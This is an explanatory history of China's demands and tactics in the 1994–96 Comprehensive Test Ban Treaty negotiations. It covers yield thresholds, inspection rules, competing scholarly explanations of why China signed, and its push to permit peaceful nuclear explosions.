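# China's negotiating demands in the 1994–96 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty talks

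## The test-ban talks and China's place in them

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, however small. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996 and opened it for signature in New York on 24 September 1996. It has not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and some of them, including China, have not.

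China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, eight weeks after its last nuclear test. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford University's security-studies centre, these were the first important multilateral disarmament talks that China attended from beginning to end. Arnett, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls China's acceptance of the treaty "a watershed in its arms control policy". China was bargaining over the verification and timing of a limit on a technology in which it trailed, and it could be in a similar position if states ever tried to cap the computing power used for AI.

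### What a test ban costs, and whom

In a nuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until it fissions. In a thermonuclear weapon, this first explosion, the "primary", sets off a second, much larger one. Engineers can test the chemical part without a nuclear reaction, but they have traditionally exploded a device to find out whether the nuclear part of a new design, such as a lighter warhead for a new missile, will work. A state that stops testing therefore keeps its proven designs but can put much less trust in new ones. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency director John Holum told negotiators in January 1996 that without tests the nuclear powers could not confidently pursue X-ray lasers driven by nuclear explosions, microwave weapons or very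 small "mini-nukes".

Computer simulations can provide some of the information that a test would, but their results must be checked against data from real explosions. A test ban therefore hinders a state least if it has a long record of tests, good instruments and powerful computers. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) differed widely in these respects. The totals below come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled for SIPRI, and the dates come from *The Nuclear Testing Tally* and a companion list, both by the Arms Control Association.

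| State | First test | Last test | Explosions | Of these, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | September 1992 | 1,032 | 815 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | August 1949 | October 1990 | 715 | 496 |
| France | February 1960 | January 1996 | 210 | 160 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1991 | 45 | 24 |
| China | October 1964 | July 1996 | 45 | 22 |

Other lists give the United States 1,030 explosions because they omit the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. SIPRI counts both, as Fedchenko explains in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*. China's 45 explosions were about 2 per cent of the 2,048 that SIPRI lists up to the day the treaty was signed, in a table reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). Britain also had 45, but from 1962 it tested jointly with the United States in Nevada, and China had no such partner.

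China began the talks with 39 tests, while France had conducted 204 by 1995 and still broke off a moratorium to carry out six more, in part because it had not yet perfected its simulations. The Japan Times' opinion article *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) cites a New York Times report that US Defense Secretary William Perry offered Beijing simulation technology in 1994 in return for signing the treaty. This is thin, second-hand evidence for the offer, though it fits the general understanding of where China was weak.

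Critics of the ban objected to this imbalance. Meeting notes from about 1993, put online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), include the argument that the American and Russian arsenals would remain some ten times larger than the other three and that a test ban "will only freeze this situation". But the disadvantage to China was limited. Arnett judged that by 1996 modernizing missiles and other delivery systems mattered more than modernizing warheads, and the treaty does not restrict missiles.

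### Why the other four had already stopped

When the talks opened, China was the only one of the five nuclear powers still testing. Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives the fullest account of how that came about. Johnson followed the negotiations in Geneva for a consortium of British disarmament groups. She had campaigned for a test ban, which may have coloured her judgements of the nuclear powers.

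Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium (a halt to testing that a state can end at will) in October 1991, under pressure from a popular movement against the test site in Kazakhstan and from bad publicity about radioactive contamination. President Mitterrand of France followed in April 1992, just after the Greens won almost 15 per cent of the vote in regional elections. Johnson suspects that Mitterrand expected the Americans to keep testing, which would have let France resume its own tests with an improved reputation.

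The American halt to testing began in Congress, where senators attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill for energy and water projects. President Bush opposed a test ban but signed the bill in the autumn of 1992, with an election coming. The law allowed a few more tests until 30 September 1996, and that date became the informal deadline for the treaty. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, after Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary heard out the weapon laboratories and concluded that they did not need more tests. Britain had no test site of its own and relied on the one in Nevada, so it had to stop too, even though it already had a device in a shaft there.

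Most of this pressure came from elections, a legislature and organised protest, which had little influence on Beijing, though embarrassment abroad had some. On 5 October 1993 China conducted an underground nuclear test, and VERTIC, a small London research group, identified it within hours from public satellite images and seismic data. Chinese officials first attributed the event to an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. Amid the criticism that followed, China publicly committed itself for the first time to a test-ban treaty, to be concluded "no later than 1996".

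China's delegates repeated the phrase often in Geneva, and Johnson reports that they also used it to mean no *earlier* than 1996. The date allowed about two tests a year until then.

### How the Conference on Disarmament worked

The Conference on Disarmament (CD) is a standing body in Geneva, close to the United Nations but legally separate from it. It had 38 members when the talks began and 61 from June 1996. It decides by consensus, and its members read that rule as giving each of them a veto over agendas and the choice of chairs as well as over treaties. Members caucus in groups left over from the Cold War (Western, Eastern European and non-aligned), and an objector can stay anonymous because its group's coordinator may report only that the group has not agreed. China sits outside these groups as a "group of one", so it had a veto but could not use a group to object anonymously. Johnson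 adds that the consensus rule gives members less equal power than it appears to, because once the major powers want a result, they pressure the holdouts or pay them. A deadlock therefore lasts only while the major powers are content with it.

The CD set up a test-ban committee with two working groups, one on verification and one on legal and institutional questions. Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico chaired the committee in 1994, Ludwik Dembinski of Poland in 1995 and Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands in 1996.

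Any delegation on the committee could put its preferred wording into a common draft, the "rolling text", inside square brackets that marked it as disputed. By September 1994 this draft had over a thousand pairs of brackets, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), and a year later it had more than 1,200. Many enclosed punctuation or shades of emphasis. There were far fewer political disputes, but a state could keep one open for years just by declining to withdraw a bracket.

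To finish the treaty, a chair had to table a clean text, with no brackets around disputed language, and challenge the delegations to reject it. Marín Bosch, the chair in 1994, prepared one in the middle of that year, hoping for a treaty before the NPT conference of April 1995. He gave up after France threatened to leave the talks, Britain responded with scorn, and China objected more quietly. Ramaker, the chair in 1996, issued an outline in March that kept the brackets, then a clean draft in May, when most governments wanted to finish.

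Much of the bargaining took place in private meetings among the five nuclear-weapon states. They were trying to settle the "activities not prohibited", their term for the kinds of small nuclear test they would still allow themselves. The other delegations seldom discussed the treaty's scope in 1994 and early 1995 because they saw little point until the five had agreed.

Inside those meetings China was usually on its own. Johnson describes the line-up until the spring of 1995 as 2:2:1, with Russia close to the United States, France close to Britain, and China apart. In an article written at the time, *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom* (1996), Johnson instead described a general alliance of the other four. China was isolated because the other four had finished or suspended full-size testing and were arguing about smaller tests, while China still needed full-size tests and had less to gain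 from smaller ones. But France and Britain also wanted the talks to go slowly, and French stalling drew most of the blame.

### China's opening position and the route to zero yield

When China first set out its position at length in Geneva, it asked for exact wording that left "no loopholes or ambiguities", as Johnson records. China said it worried that more advanced nuclear powers would use any gap to go on improving their weapons. For the same reason, it refused to build on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had driven testing underground and China had never signed. It proposed to ban any nuclear-weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy". This wording set the permitted yield (the energy released, measured against TNT) at zero, but it covered only weapon tests, leaving room for the separate article China wanted on peaceful explosions.

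The other four nuclear powers each named the yield they wanted the treaty to allow. The United States wanted 1.8 kilograms, the most its warheads were supposed to release in an accident, and called that "zero". Britain wanted about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. With the partial exception of Britain, which used American facilities, countries with less experience and poorer equipment wanted higher limits, because a laboratory with poorer instruments needs a bigger explosion to get useful results. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at an American environmental group, calculated that tests of 100 to 200 tons, within the range France wanted, would let designers partly check new primaries for thermonuclear weapons.

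China would not name a figure for the yield it would permit. In 1995 the Acronym Institute judged that China opposed allowing any yield mainly to block a limit of a few kilograms, which it thought only the Americans could exploit. If the five nuclear-weapon states did settle on a threshold, China reportedly wanted a high one, perhaps 500 tons. Arnett's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban* also reports that all five, including China, were anxious in 1994 to keep the option of very small tests. These accounts come from reports about closed meetings, several of them by Johnson or the institute she co-founded, so they are not independent of one another. They suggest that zero yield was China's second choice, and that it could defend this position in public without embarrassment.

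It got that outcome in 1995, largely through disputes among others. In June France announced that it would resume testing, and news leaked that the Pentagon was pressing for a 500-ton threshold. Protests and boycotts of French goods followed in several countries. In Washington, JASON, a panel of scientists, reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep existing warheads safe. France endorsed a complete ban on 10 August, and Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield" the next day. Britain followed in September, and Russia confirmed its agreement only in May 1996.

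Johnson gives most of the credit to public pressure and to the non-nuclear states. The Acronym Institute's 1996 report gives China a larger role, arguing that because China would not accept 1.8 kilograms as zero, Clinton had to choose between a true zero and a threshold far higher than the non-nuclear states would tolerate. Both accounts can be right, since China's refusal ruled out the 1.8-kilogram compromise and the protests ruled out a much higher threshold.

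The negotiators chose Australia's wording, which banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". In March 1996 China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, withdrew China's phrase about releasing nuclear energy and reminded the Conference on Disarmament that China had opposed thresholds all along. The concession was larger than it sounded, because China had asked for precision and settled for a text that does not define a nuclear explosion and relies on a shared understanding that the limit is zero.

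### The course of the talks

The dates of China's last test and the final votes come from the Arms Control Association and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The other dates come from Johnson's history.

- 25 January 1994: the CD adopts its negotiating mandate and the talks begin.
- July 1994: Marín Bosch abandons the plan for a clean draft.
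- 11 May 1995: the NPT conference extends that treaty indefinitely and sets 1996 as the target for a test ban. China tests four days later.
- 10–11 August 1995: France and the United States accept zero yield.
- 28 March 1996: Ramaker tables an outline treaty.
- 28 May 1996: Ramaker tables a clean draft, with a revised version on 28 June.
- 29 July 1996: China carries out its last test.
- 22 August 1996: the negotiations end in Geneva, where India has blocked consensus.
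- 10 September 1996: the UN General Assembly adopts the text by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.
- 24 September 1996: the treaty opens for signature, and China signs.

### What China asked for

Apart from the wording on scope, China's main demands were these:

- The treaty should permit peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), for civilian work such as excavation, under international supervision.
- International inspectors should visit a suspected test site only after two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council had voted for the visit.
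- Evidence from a state's own satellites, sensors and spies should not be enough to justify an inspection.
- The treaty should bind nobody until a demanding list of states had ratified it.
- The nuclear-weapon states should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against states that have none.
- A separate article should protect the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

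China did not hold to all of these demands equally firmly. In September 1995 it gave up preamble language on the complete destruction of nuclear arms. In his outline of March 1996, Ramaker put four Chinese articles in brackets at the very end, politely signaling to Beijing that they would not be adopted. They covered peaceful nuclear explosions, nuclear energy, security assurances and the treaty's relation to other agreements. China kept pressing for the article on peaceful explosions until June.

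## Three explanations of China's conduct

China defended its demands for more than two years, dropped several of them within a few months in 1996, and then signed. Chinese officials say China was a weaker nuclear power that negotiated in good faith and guarded itself against abuse. Many observers in Geneva thought China was stretching out the talks until its weapon designers had finished testing. Several Western scholars argue that China accepted a treaty that hurt it militarily because staying out would have damaged its standing abroad.

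### China's own account

The fullest Chinese account is a 1998 report published by Stanford and written by Zou Yunhua, a member of the Geneva delegation. According to CISAC's summary of it, China wanted a fair, reasonable and verifiable treaty that every state would join and that would never expire. Late in the talks, China held out for safeguards against the abuse of on-site inspections and for a rule that the treaty take effect only when every state able to test had joined, meaning the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. China was not fully satisfied with the final text but thought it was balanced overall and the best result available.

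Zou gives several reasons why China signed. China had long called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. It wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth, which it had steadily put ahead of its military build-up. It also already had a nuclear force good enough for self-defence under its no-first-use policy.

Sha Zukang, who became China's chief negotiator in 1995, has explained why China distrusted arms control treaties and institutions. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), conducted by Katrin Heilmann, he recalled decades of American sanctions and encirclement, and nuclear threats from both superpowers. Other governments had written the NPT before China joined the United Nations. Sha said that Chinese officials at first even saw the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a "watchdog" for the developed countries. Given that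 history, China was showing ordinary caution when it wanted inspections to require a large majority vote and limits on the use of foreign intelligence.

Sha (2014) also blamed the United States for what happened after 1996 in a China Daily article, *US can untie the nuclear knot*. He wrote that Washington had forced Britain to stop testing, supported protests against France and put great pressure on China, and that the US Senate had then refused to ratify the treaty. He concluded that the Americans wanted to secure the overwhelming superiority of their arsenal. He also said he firmly believed that China would ratify if the United States did.

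China did meet its 1996 deadline, and only the host country signed before it, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out.

Some of the best support for this account comes from an American scholar's doctoral dissertation. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis 2004) argued that Chinese leaders thought a small force was enough to deter a nuclear attack, however large or advanced the attacker's arsenal. When Lewis wrote, China deployed only about 80 warheads and stored them apart from their missiles. Leaders who thought this way could give up testing without feeling much less safe, and they would gain if the ban also restrained everyone else.

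Zou's report, though, is better evidence for what happened in the talks, and for how China justified itself, than for why China acted. The biography in her *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999) describes her as a senior colonel in the armaments department of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who had attended the Geneva meetings on seismic and other verification. She saw a good deal at first hand, and Lewis relies on her report for details such as the letters the Chinese and American presidents exchanged about inspections in the summer of 1996. But she was also a serving officer explaining to American readers a treaty that her government had already signed. CISAC's summary presents China's halt to testing as a way to build confidence that China would sign and to join a world trend. It leaves out the needs of the weapon laboratories, which Zou's colleagues must have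 known well. Sha's account has the same limits, since he was recalling the high point of his career some twenty years later.

### Delay until the tests were done

From the start, people suspected China of playing for time. In April 1996 the Acronym Institute wrote that China and France had both had domestic reasons to prevent a treaty before that year. China wanted to keep testing, and France wanted to keep the option open until it had elected a new president in May 1995. In a 1996 article, the American political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston mentioned a suspicion among delegates that China hoped to drag the talks past the end of the year. American officials had a more precise idea of China's timetable. A State Department memorandum of February 1994, which Lewis quotes, described "an accelerated test series to satisfy the military's minimum requirements" and cited evidence that China planned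 to stop in 1996. Some French diplomats suspected that Washington and Beijing had reached a private understanding before the talks began.

According to this explanation, China made its more extreme demands so that it could trade them away later. Lewis lists three "treaty-killing proposals": permission for peaceful nuclear explosions, a promise by the United States not to use nuclear weapons first, and an international network of monitoring satellites, which most others considered unnecessary and too expensive. A delegation that must avoid an agreement without walking out can defend such proposals as matters of principle for as long as it needs to, then give them up without losing much and take credit for flexibility. Chinese participants confirmed to Lewis that they had instructions not to agree to a test ban before 1996. This is the most direct evidence of deliberate timing, although it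 comes from anonymous interviews.

Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, also thought China's opening positions had probably bought time for its test programme. They pointed out that China backed away from its main objections and made several important concessions shortly after announcing, in early June 1996, that it would stop after one more test.

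The planning began years before the talks. Lewis found an account of it in a Chinese collection of biographies of the country's weapon scientists. In the mid-1980s Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two former directors of the institute where physicists worked on China's warheads, began to worry that the United States would agree to a test ban. They reasoned that the Americans were learning less and less from each test and could stop when politics required it. China had proved the principles of a smaller warhead but had not turned them into a weapon. Deng, who was seriously ill, called a colleague named Hu Side to the hospital and asked him to draft a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The report, dated 2 April 1986, was a request for faster testing so that China could complete a miniaturised warhead before a ban. The Central Committee approved it and put Hu Side and another scientist,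 Hu Renning, in charge of planning the tests.

Lewis thinks the promise of a treaty "no later than 1996" followed from this programme. China made the promise on the day of its October 1993 test, which Lewis identifies as the first full-scale test of a warhead for a new mobile missile, the DF-31. On this reading, China knew by then roughly how many more tests it needed. Lewis infers this from dates and estimated explosive yields, as no published Chinese document connects the promise to the test programme.

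Even so, Lewis denies that China slowed the talks. The nuclear powers began to settle on zero yield only in August 1995, and Lewis argues that the treaty could not have reached the UN General Assembly before September 1996 whatever China did. This argument concerns the effect of China's tactics more than their purpose, though a delegation has little need to stall when others are already doing so. The Acronym Institute reported that each of the five nuclear-weapon states, not only China, had a strategy for protecting its arsenal from the treaty, and that France and Britain wanted a right to conduct safety tests "in exceptional circumstances".

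Critics sympathetic to India accuse China of obstructing the treaty after 1996 as well. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, a commentary on the Australian policy site The Strategist, argues that China's stubbornness deserves more of the blame for the treaty not being in force. It says India had proposed letting the treaty take effect after 65 ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A strict entry-into-force rule could have suited a government that wanted credit for signing without being fully bound by the treaty.

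### Costly cooperation

A wish for more time does not explain why China signed at all. Johnston wrote in 1996 that China could probably have blocked the negotiations before they started by joining with Britain and France. Instead, as Gill and Medeiros point out, China accepted verified limits on its own weapons capabilities for the first time in a multilateral treaty. Its earlier commitments on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica had not meaningfully limited its arsenal, and it had refused to join talks on reducing nuclear forces.

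Sun (1997), a weapon physicist at the Chinese institute that Deng and Yu had directed, concluded in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* that the ban would constrain China more than the other nuclear powers. Sun based this on how mature each power's programme was and how well each had prepared for the end of testing. In return, Sun wanted deeper cuts in the largest arsenals, promises by all the nuclear powers not to strike first, and continued respect for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. US intelligence also judged, in unclassified assessments cited by Lewis, that China would need more tests to develop a lighter warhead comparable to the American W-88.

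*Social States*, Johnston's book on China's behaviour in security institutions from 1980 to 2000, looks to social psychology to explain why a government so concerned with military power would accept the test ban. It examines three ways in which membership of an institution can change a state's conduct: officials may copy how others behave there, respond to praise and blame, or change their minds. Johnston's argument about the test ban depends mainly on praise and blame. Lewis distinguishes two versions of this argument. Chinese leaders may have feared that a bad reputation would leave their country isolated in a dangerous world, or they may have disliked condemnation for its own sake, partly because they identified personally with the state.

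China certainly had blame to avoid. By February 1996 it was the only country still testing. The treaty had almost universal support among developing countries, which China claimed to side with, and decades of Chinese speeches in favour of disarmament would have made a refusal awkward. Japan suspended its grants to China, and protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Central Asia. When China announced its moratorium in July 1996, it called the decision partly "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". That statement proves little, since a government that had simply finished its tests would have had good reason to say the same.

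A story Sha told Heilmann better shows how concern for China's standing worked in private. In the spring of 1995 the members of the NPT had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. Sha had spent years working for an indefinite extension, but learned just before the conference opened that Beijing had decided on 25 years. He says he got the decision reversed. He argued that it would be "politically wrong" to oppose an indefinite extension because many of its sponsors were poor states friendly to China. He also warned that a 25-year limit might encourage others to prepare their own bombs, and pointed out that the sponsors already made up the majority they needed. Appeals to China's standing among developing countries could therefore persuade Beijing, at least when security concerns supported the same choice. But Sha is the only source for this story, and said he had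 never told anyone before.

Lewis doubts that pressure had much to do with China's decision to join the test ban. China already planned to stop testing in 1996. Lewis argues that if embarrassment had been its main concern, it could have declared a moratorium and stayed out of the treaty, which would have satisfied most critics without exposing it to inspections. Lewis also takes China's hard bargaining over inspections as a sign that it was prepared to reject the treaty. Johnston replies that by then China had accepted the core of the treaty and was haggling over verification. The moratorium argument is Lewis's strongest, but it is more convincing for 1995 than for September 1996, when refusing to sign would have left China and India opposed to nearly every other country.

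China may also have given up less by signing the treaty than Sun thought. In 1999, answering American charges that it had stolen warhead designs, the Chinese government said it had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturisation by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. It had an obvious motive to say so, but Gill and Medeiros allow that, if the claim was true, confidence in the arsenal may have made the decision to sign easier. The Bonn International Center for Conversion (BICC), a German research institute, adds that China had been converting its defence industry to civilian work since the early 1980s, so new arms control commitments fitted its existing economic policy.

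### The argument inside the Chinese government

Chinese officials disagreed among themselves about the treaty. Gill and Medeiros describe a dispute roughly between the Foreign Ministry on one side and the PLA and the weapons laboratories on the other.

The military and the scientists argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign a ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. They pointed to the gap in testing experience and to heavy American spending on keeping warheads reliable without tests. If the United States also built effective missile defences, China might no longer be sure that enough of its warheads would get through in a retaliatory strike.

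The Foreign Ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that obstructing the treaty would limit what its diplomats could achieve elsewhere. It also argued that a test ban would strengthen the NPT, help keep the peace that economic growth required, and push the United States and Russia towards further disarmament. Sha was especially active in putting this case to military leaders. The top leadership sided with the ministry and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. According to Gill and Medeiros, the winning arguments were about China's national interest, and there is little sign that its leaders had come to believe in cooperative security as such.

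The two camps overlapped. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally and called the American demand to ban all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". Zou, an army officer, had written two years earlier that a test ban was inevitable. Officials from both camps sat on the Geneva delegation, and Lewis's interviews suggest that they disagreed there about inspections.

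It is less clear when the leaders decided. Chinese officials kept to the 1996 target from the beginning of the talks, so Gill and Medeiros think the leaders had decided in principle by 1993 at the latest. They suggest that the leaders may have expected to go on testing after 1996 until the treaty entered into force, or to use an exemption for peaceful explosions. If the leaders offered the military either prospect, some of China's demands in Geneva may have been part of that bargain as well as a tactic against other delegations.

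When the leadership stopped the tests, it tried to console the people who had lost the argument. Its July 1996 announcement praised the "indelible historical feats" of the soldiers, scientists and workers who had built the bomb. In the autumn of 1997 the Foreign Ministry gained an arms control department, headed by Sha. The evidence for this dispute comes largely from interviews, and diplomats probably talked to foreign scholars more readily than weapon designers did. That could make the ministry's role look larger than it was.

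### What each explanation predicts

Sha stated the first prediction about ratification himself. The rest are inferences from the three explanations.

| | China's own account | Delay and protection | Costly cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explosions | China has a real civilian use in mind and gives way only if it can raise the matter again | China drops the demand once it no longer needs more time | China drops the demand when developing countries fail to support it |
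| Inspections | China resists anything that could serve as cover for spying, even after its last test | China softens its position once it has settled the date of its last test | China bargains hard but would sign even if it lost |
| Test dates | China stops by the date it promised | Tests follow a fixed plan, and concessions wait for its end | The leadership stops while the military still wants more tests |
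| Ratification | China ratifies soon after the United States | China finds reasons to wait even if the United States ratifies | China ratifies when holding out would isolate it |

The explanations are partly compatible because they answer somewhat different questions. China could have timed its signature to suit its test programme, signed because a refusal would have hurt its reputation, and still sincerely feared that inspectors would spy. Gill and Medeiros, for example, combine the second and third columns of the table. In their account, the opening positions gave the military time, and the final decision went against it. The explanations conflict more over individual demands. For instance, if China demanded the right to peaceful explosions only to trade it away, its own account is wrong on that point, even if it is right about inspections.

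The explanations conflict most sharply over the state of the weapon programme in July 1996. If China had completed every test it wanted by then, it sacrificed little by signing, and there is little need to cite international pressure as the reason. If the designers still wanted more tests, signing was a real sacrifice. Lewis's evidence suggests a position between the two, in which China had finished the one new warhead it had planned since the 1980s but gave up the chance to develop a lighter one later.

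## The demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions

China demanded that the treaty exempt peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), and almost every other delegation opposed the demand. It is relevant to whether China's weapon designers had finished their work by 1996, because a right to civilian explosions would have let them keep learning from nuclear explosions after weapon tests stopped.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union found

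Edward Teller and his colleagues at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, developed the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions in the late 1950s, partly to head off a test ban. A nuclear charge small enough to lower down a drill hole can release as much energy as many thousands of tonnes of TNT, so it seemed a cheap way to move earth and crack rock. The United States carried out 27 civilian tests between 1961 and 1973, according to *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. The Soviet Union carried out about 124 from 1965 until the late 1980s, though sources disagree on the number.

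Most proposals in Plowshare, the American programme, were for earthmoving, above all for a new canal across Central America. In the Sedan test of July 1962, engineers buried a 104-kiloton charge 194 metres down in the Nevada desert. The blast threw out more than 10 million tonnes of earth and left a crater 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. It also produced more fallout than any other Plowshare test, with the heaviest concentrations in Iowa and South Dakota. In three later tests, engineers tried to release natural gas from dense rock. They freed enough for commercial production, but the gas contained too much tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to be sold. Plowshare ended in 1975 without leading to any commercial projects.

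The Soviet programme was larger and had some successes. Soviet engineers hollowed out storage caverns in salt, tried to raise the output of oil and gas fields, and used seismic waves from 39 explosions to study the Earth's deep interior. They were most successful at putting out burning gas wells. At Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, a well had burned for almost three years and was losing more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. In 1966 engineers drilled to within about 35 metres of the well, roughly 1,500 metres underground, and set off a 30-kiloton charge. The fire went out at once. They tried the method five times in all, and it failed once.

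Nuclear excavation was less successful. In 1965 a 140-kiloton explosion at Chagan in Kazakhstan dammed a river and created a reservoir, but about a fifth of its radioactive products escaped. In the 1990s the water in the crater was still about a hundred times more radioactive than drinking-water standards allow. Soviet planners also wanted to use several hundred charges to dig 65 kilometres of a canal to carry water from the Arctic to the Volga. A test in 1971 showed that this would not work in the waterlogged ground at the southern end, and the planners had abandoned the canal by the mid-1980s.

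### Why a civilian charge is also a bomb

The charge in a civilian explosion works the same way as a warhead. Designers can make it narrower to fit a drill hole, or reduce its fallout, but this takes weapon-design skills, and firing it shows them whether a nuclear design works. Arzamas-16, a Soviet weapons laboratory, adapted military explosives for civilian use and built the charge for Urtabulak. About 30 further Soviet tests served to develop the explosives themselves.

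Outsiders also had trouble telling peaceful nuclear explosions from weapon tests. When radioactive material from Chagan turned up over Japan, the United States took the explosion for a weapon test and complained that it broke the Partial Test Ban Treaty. India called its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, a peaceful one, although the World Nuclear Association points out that India had no civilian programme that the explosion could have been part of.

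In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited individual civilian nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons and groups of them to a total of 1,500. It also required the two governments to share information and allow access to the site. But weapon tests were still legal then, so neither side had much reason to disguise one as a civilian explosion. Under a complete test ban, civilian explosions would be the only legal kind, and a weapons laboratory would have far more reason to use one as cover for a weapon test.

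### China's case and the replies to it

Sha set out the Chinese argument on 28 March 1996, in a speech printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). He argued that arms control should not hinder peaceful science and technology, so it would be "incorrect" for the treaty to ban PNEs. He pointed out that the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, both provided for them. He said China had a huge population and little energy or mineral wealth per head, so it "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". He accepted that states might misuse PNEs, and proposed a strict approval procedure with international monitors on site throughout.

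The NPT gave China's demand only limited support. Article V requires the treaty's members to make the potential benefits of peaceful explosions available to states without nuclear weapons, under international observation and without charging them for research and development. It therefore gave China, as a nuclear-weapon state, a duty to others but no entitlement of its own. Sha still had a point, because Article V can apply only if someone may lawfully set off such explosions, so a complete ban would make it meaningless. But only the United States and the Soviet Union had ever carried out civilian programmes, and most of the non-nuclear states that the article was meant to benefit now wanted PNEs banned.

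A senior Chinese general admitted to the test-ban committee that the superpowers had given up their peaceful nuclear explosion programmes amid environmental worries and with little economic return, according to Johnson's history of the talks for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The general argued that this was no reason to ban the technology, since it might still prove useful.

Sha named no project in March, but two experts proposed one at a meeting of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics in December 1995. They wanted to divert the Brahmaputra, which rises in Tibet, to water the Gobi desert and the dry country south of it. According to Outlook India's *A River Runs Through It*, they argued that the dry region covered about 27 per cent of China's land but had only 7 per cent of its water, and that the diversion could raise food output by about 30 per cent in a decade.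 The water would have to cross a mountain range through a channel some 200 kilometres long, which the experts thought conventional methods could not dig.

The channel proposal is the best evidence that anyone in China wanted PNEs for their own sake, but it is ambiguous. The academy's scientists may have believed in the channel, but because the academy designs China's nuclear weapons, they also had an obvious interest in keeping the right to set off nuclear charges. The scheme also didn't fit the occasional, closely watched explosion that Sha described in Geneva. Soviet planners had expected to need several hundred charges for 65 kilometres of much easier ground.

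Other governments refused for various reasons. On the day Sha spoke, Austria's ambassador opposed all PNEs because of their effects on health and the environment, and said disputes over whether an explosion was peaceful would be inevitable. The Czech delegate, in the same Conference on Disarmament record, called them useless and said they lacked credibility. Pakistan, though close to China, told the conference that PNEs contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Its main worry was that India might gain from them militarily.

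### From an exemption to a clause on reviews

China knew other states feared that peaceful nuclear explosions could be used to develop weapons, so it at first proposed that only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states be allowed to conduct them, under the strictest international monitoring. India responded with an amendment to add "States Parties which had conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". This would have included India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful.

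Johnson thinks India wanted recognition as a nuclear power and, not expecting to get it, also wanted to make trouble for a rival. The amendment exposed a flaw in China's proposal. Limiting peaceful explosions to the five nuclear-weapon states would have given them another privilege in a treaty meant to treat all its members alike, while extending the right to others would have allowed explosions by states that the NPT was meant to keep from having nuclear explosives.

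Support grew for the wording Australia proposed in March 1995, which ruled out peaceful nuclear explosions by banning "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. By early 1996 China was almost the only delegation that did not accept it.

China's demand then received some unexpected help. On 22 February 1996 Iran presented a complete draft treaty that would have let a state request a peaceful nuclear explosion "in exceptional circumstances". The state would have to demonstrate a real benefit, and four fifths of the Conference of States Parties, the assembly of all the treaty's members, would have to agree. At about the same time Russian diplomats circulated an idea from the 1977–80 test-ban talks, though Russia never formally proposed it. The treaty would impose a moratorium on peaceful nuclear explosions until someone found a way to carry them out without any military benefit.

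Several governments that had opposed PNEs liked these ideas because they feared that China might wreck the treaty over the issue, and they assumed that nobody would ever win four fifths of the votes. Disarmament campaigners in Geneva thought this was a serious mistake, because both texts would have given weapon designers a lawful reason to keep working. A state applying for an explosion would first need evidence that its device would bring benefits and had no military value, and it could get that evidence only by research. The campaigners warned that a harmless-looking concession to China could become "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories".

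Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico came to accept this view, according to Johnson, who was one of the campaigners. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, suggested an alternative to China. The treaty would not mention PNEs, and its members could still amend it later if a real need arose. China was not ready to accept that, and it had no open supporters left when Sha gave his speech on 28 March.

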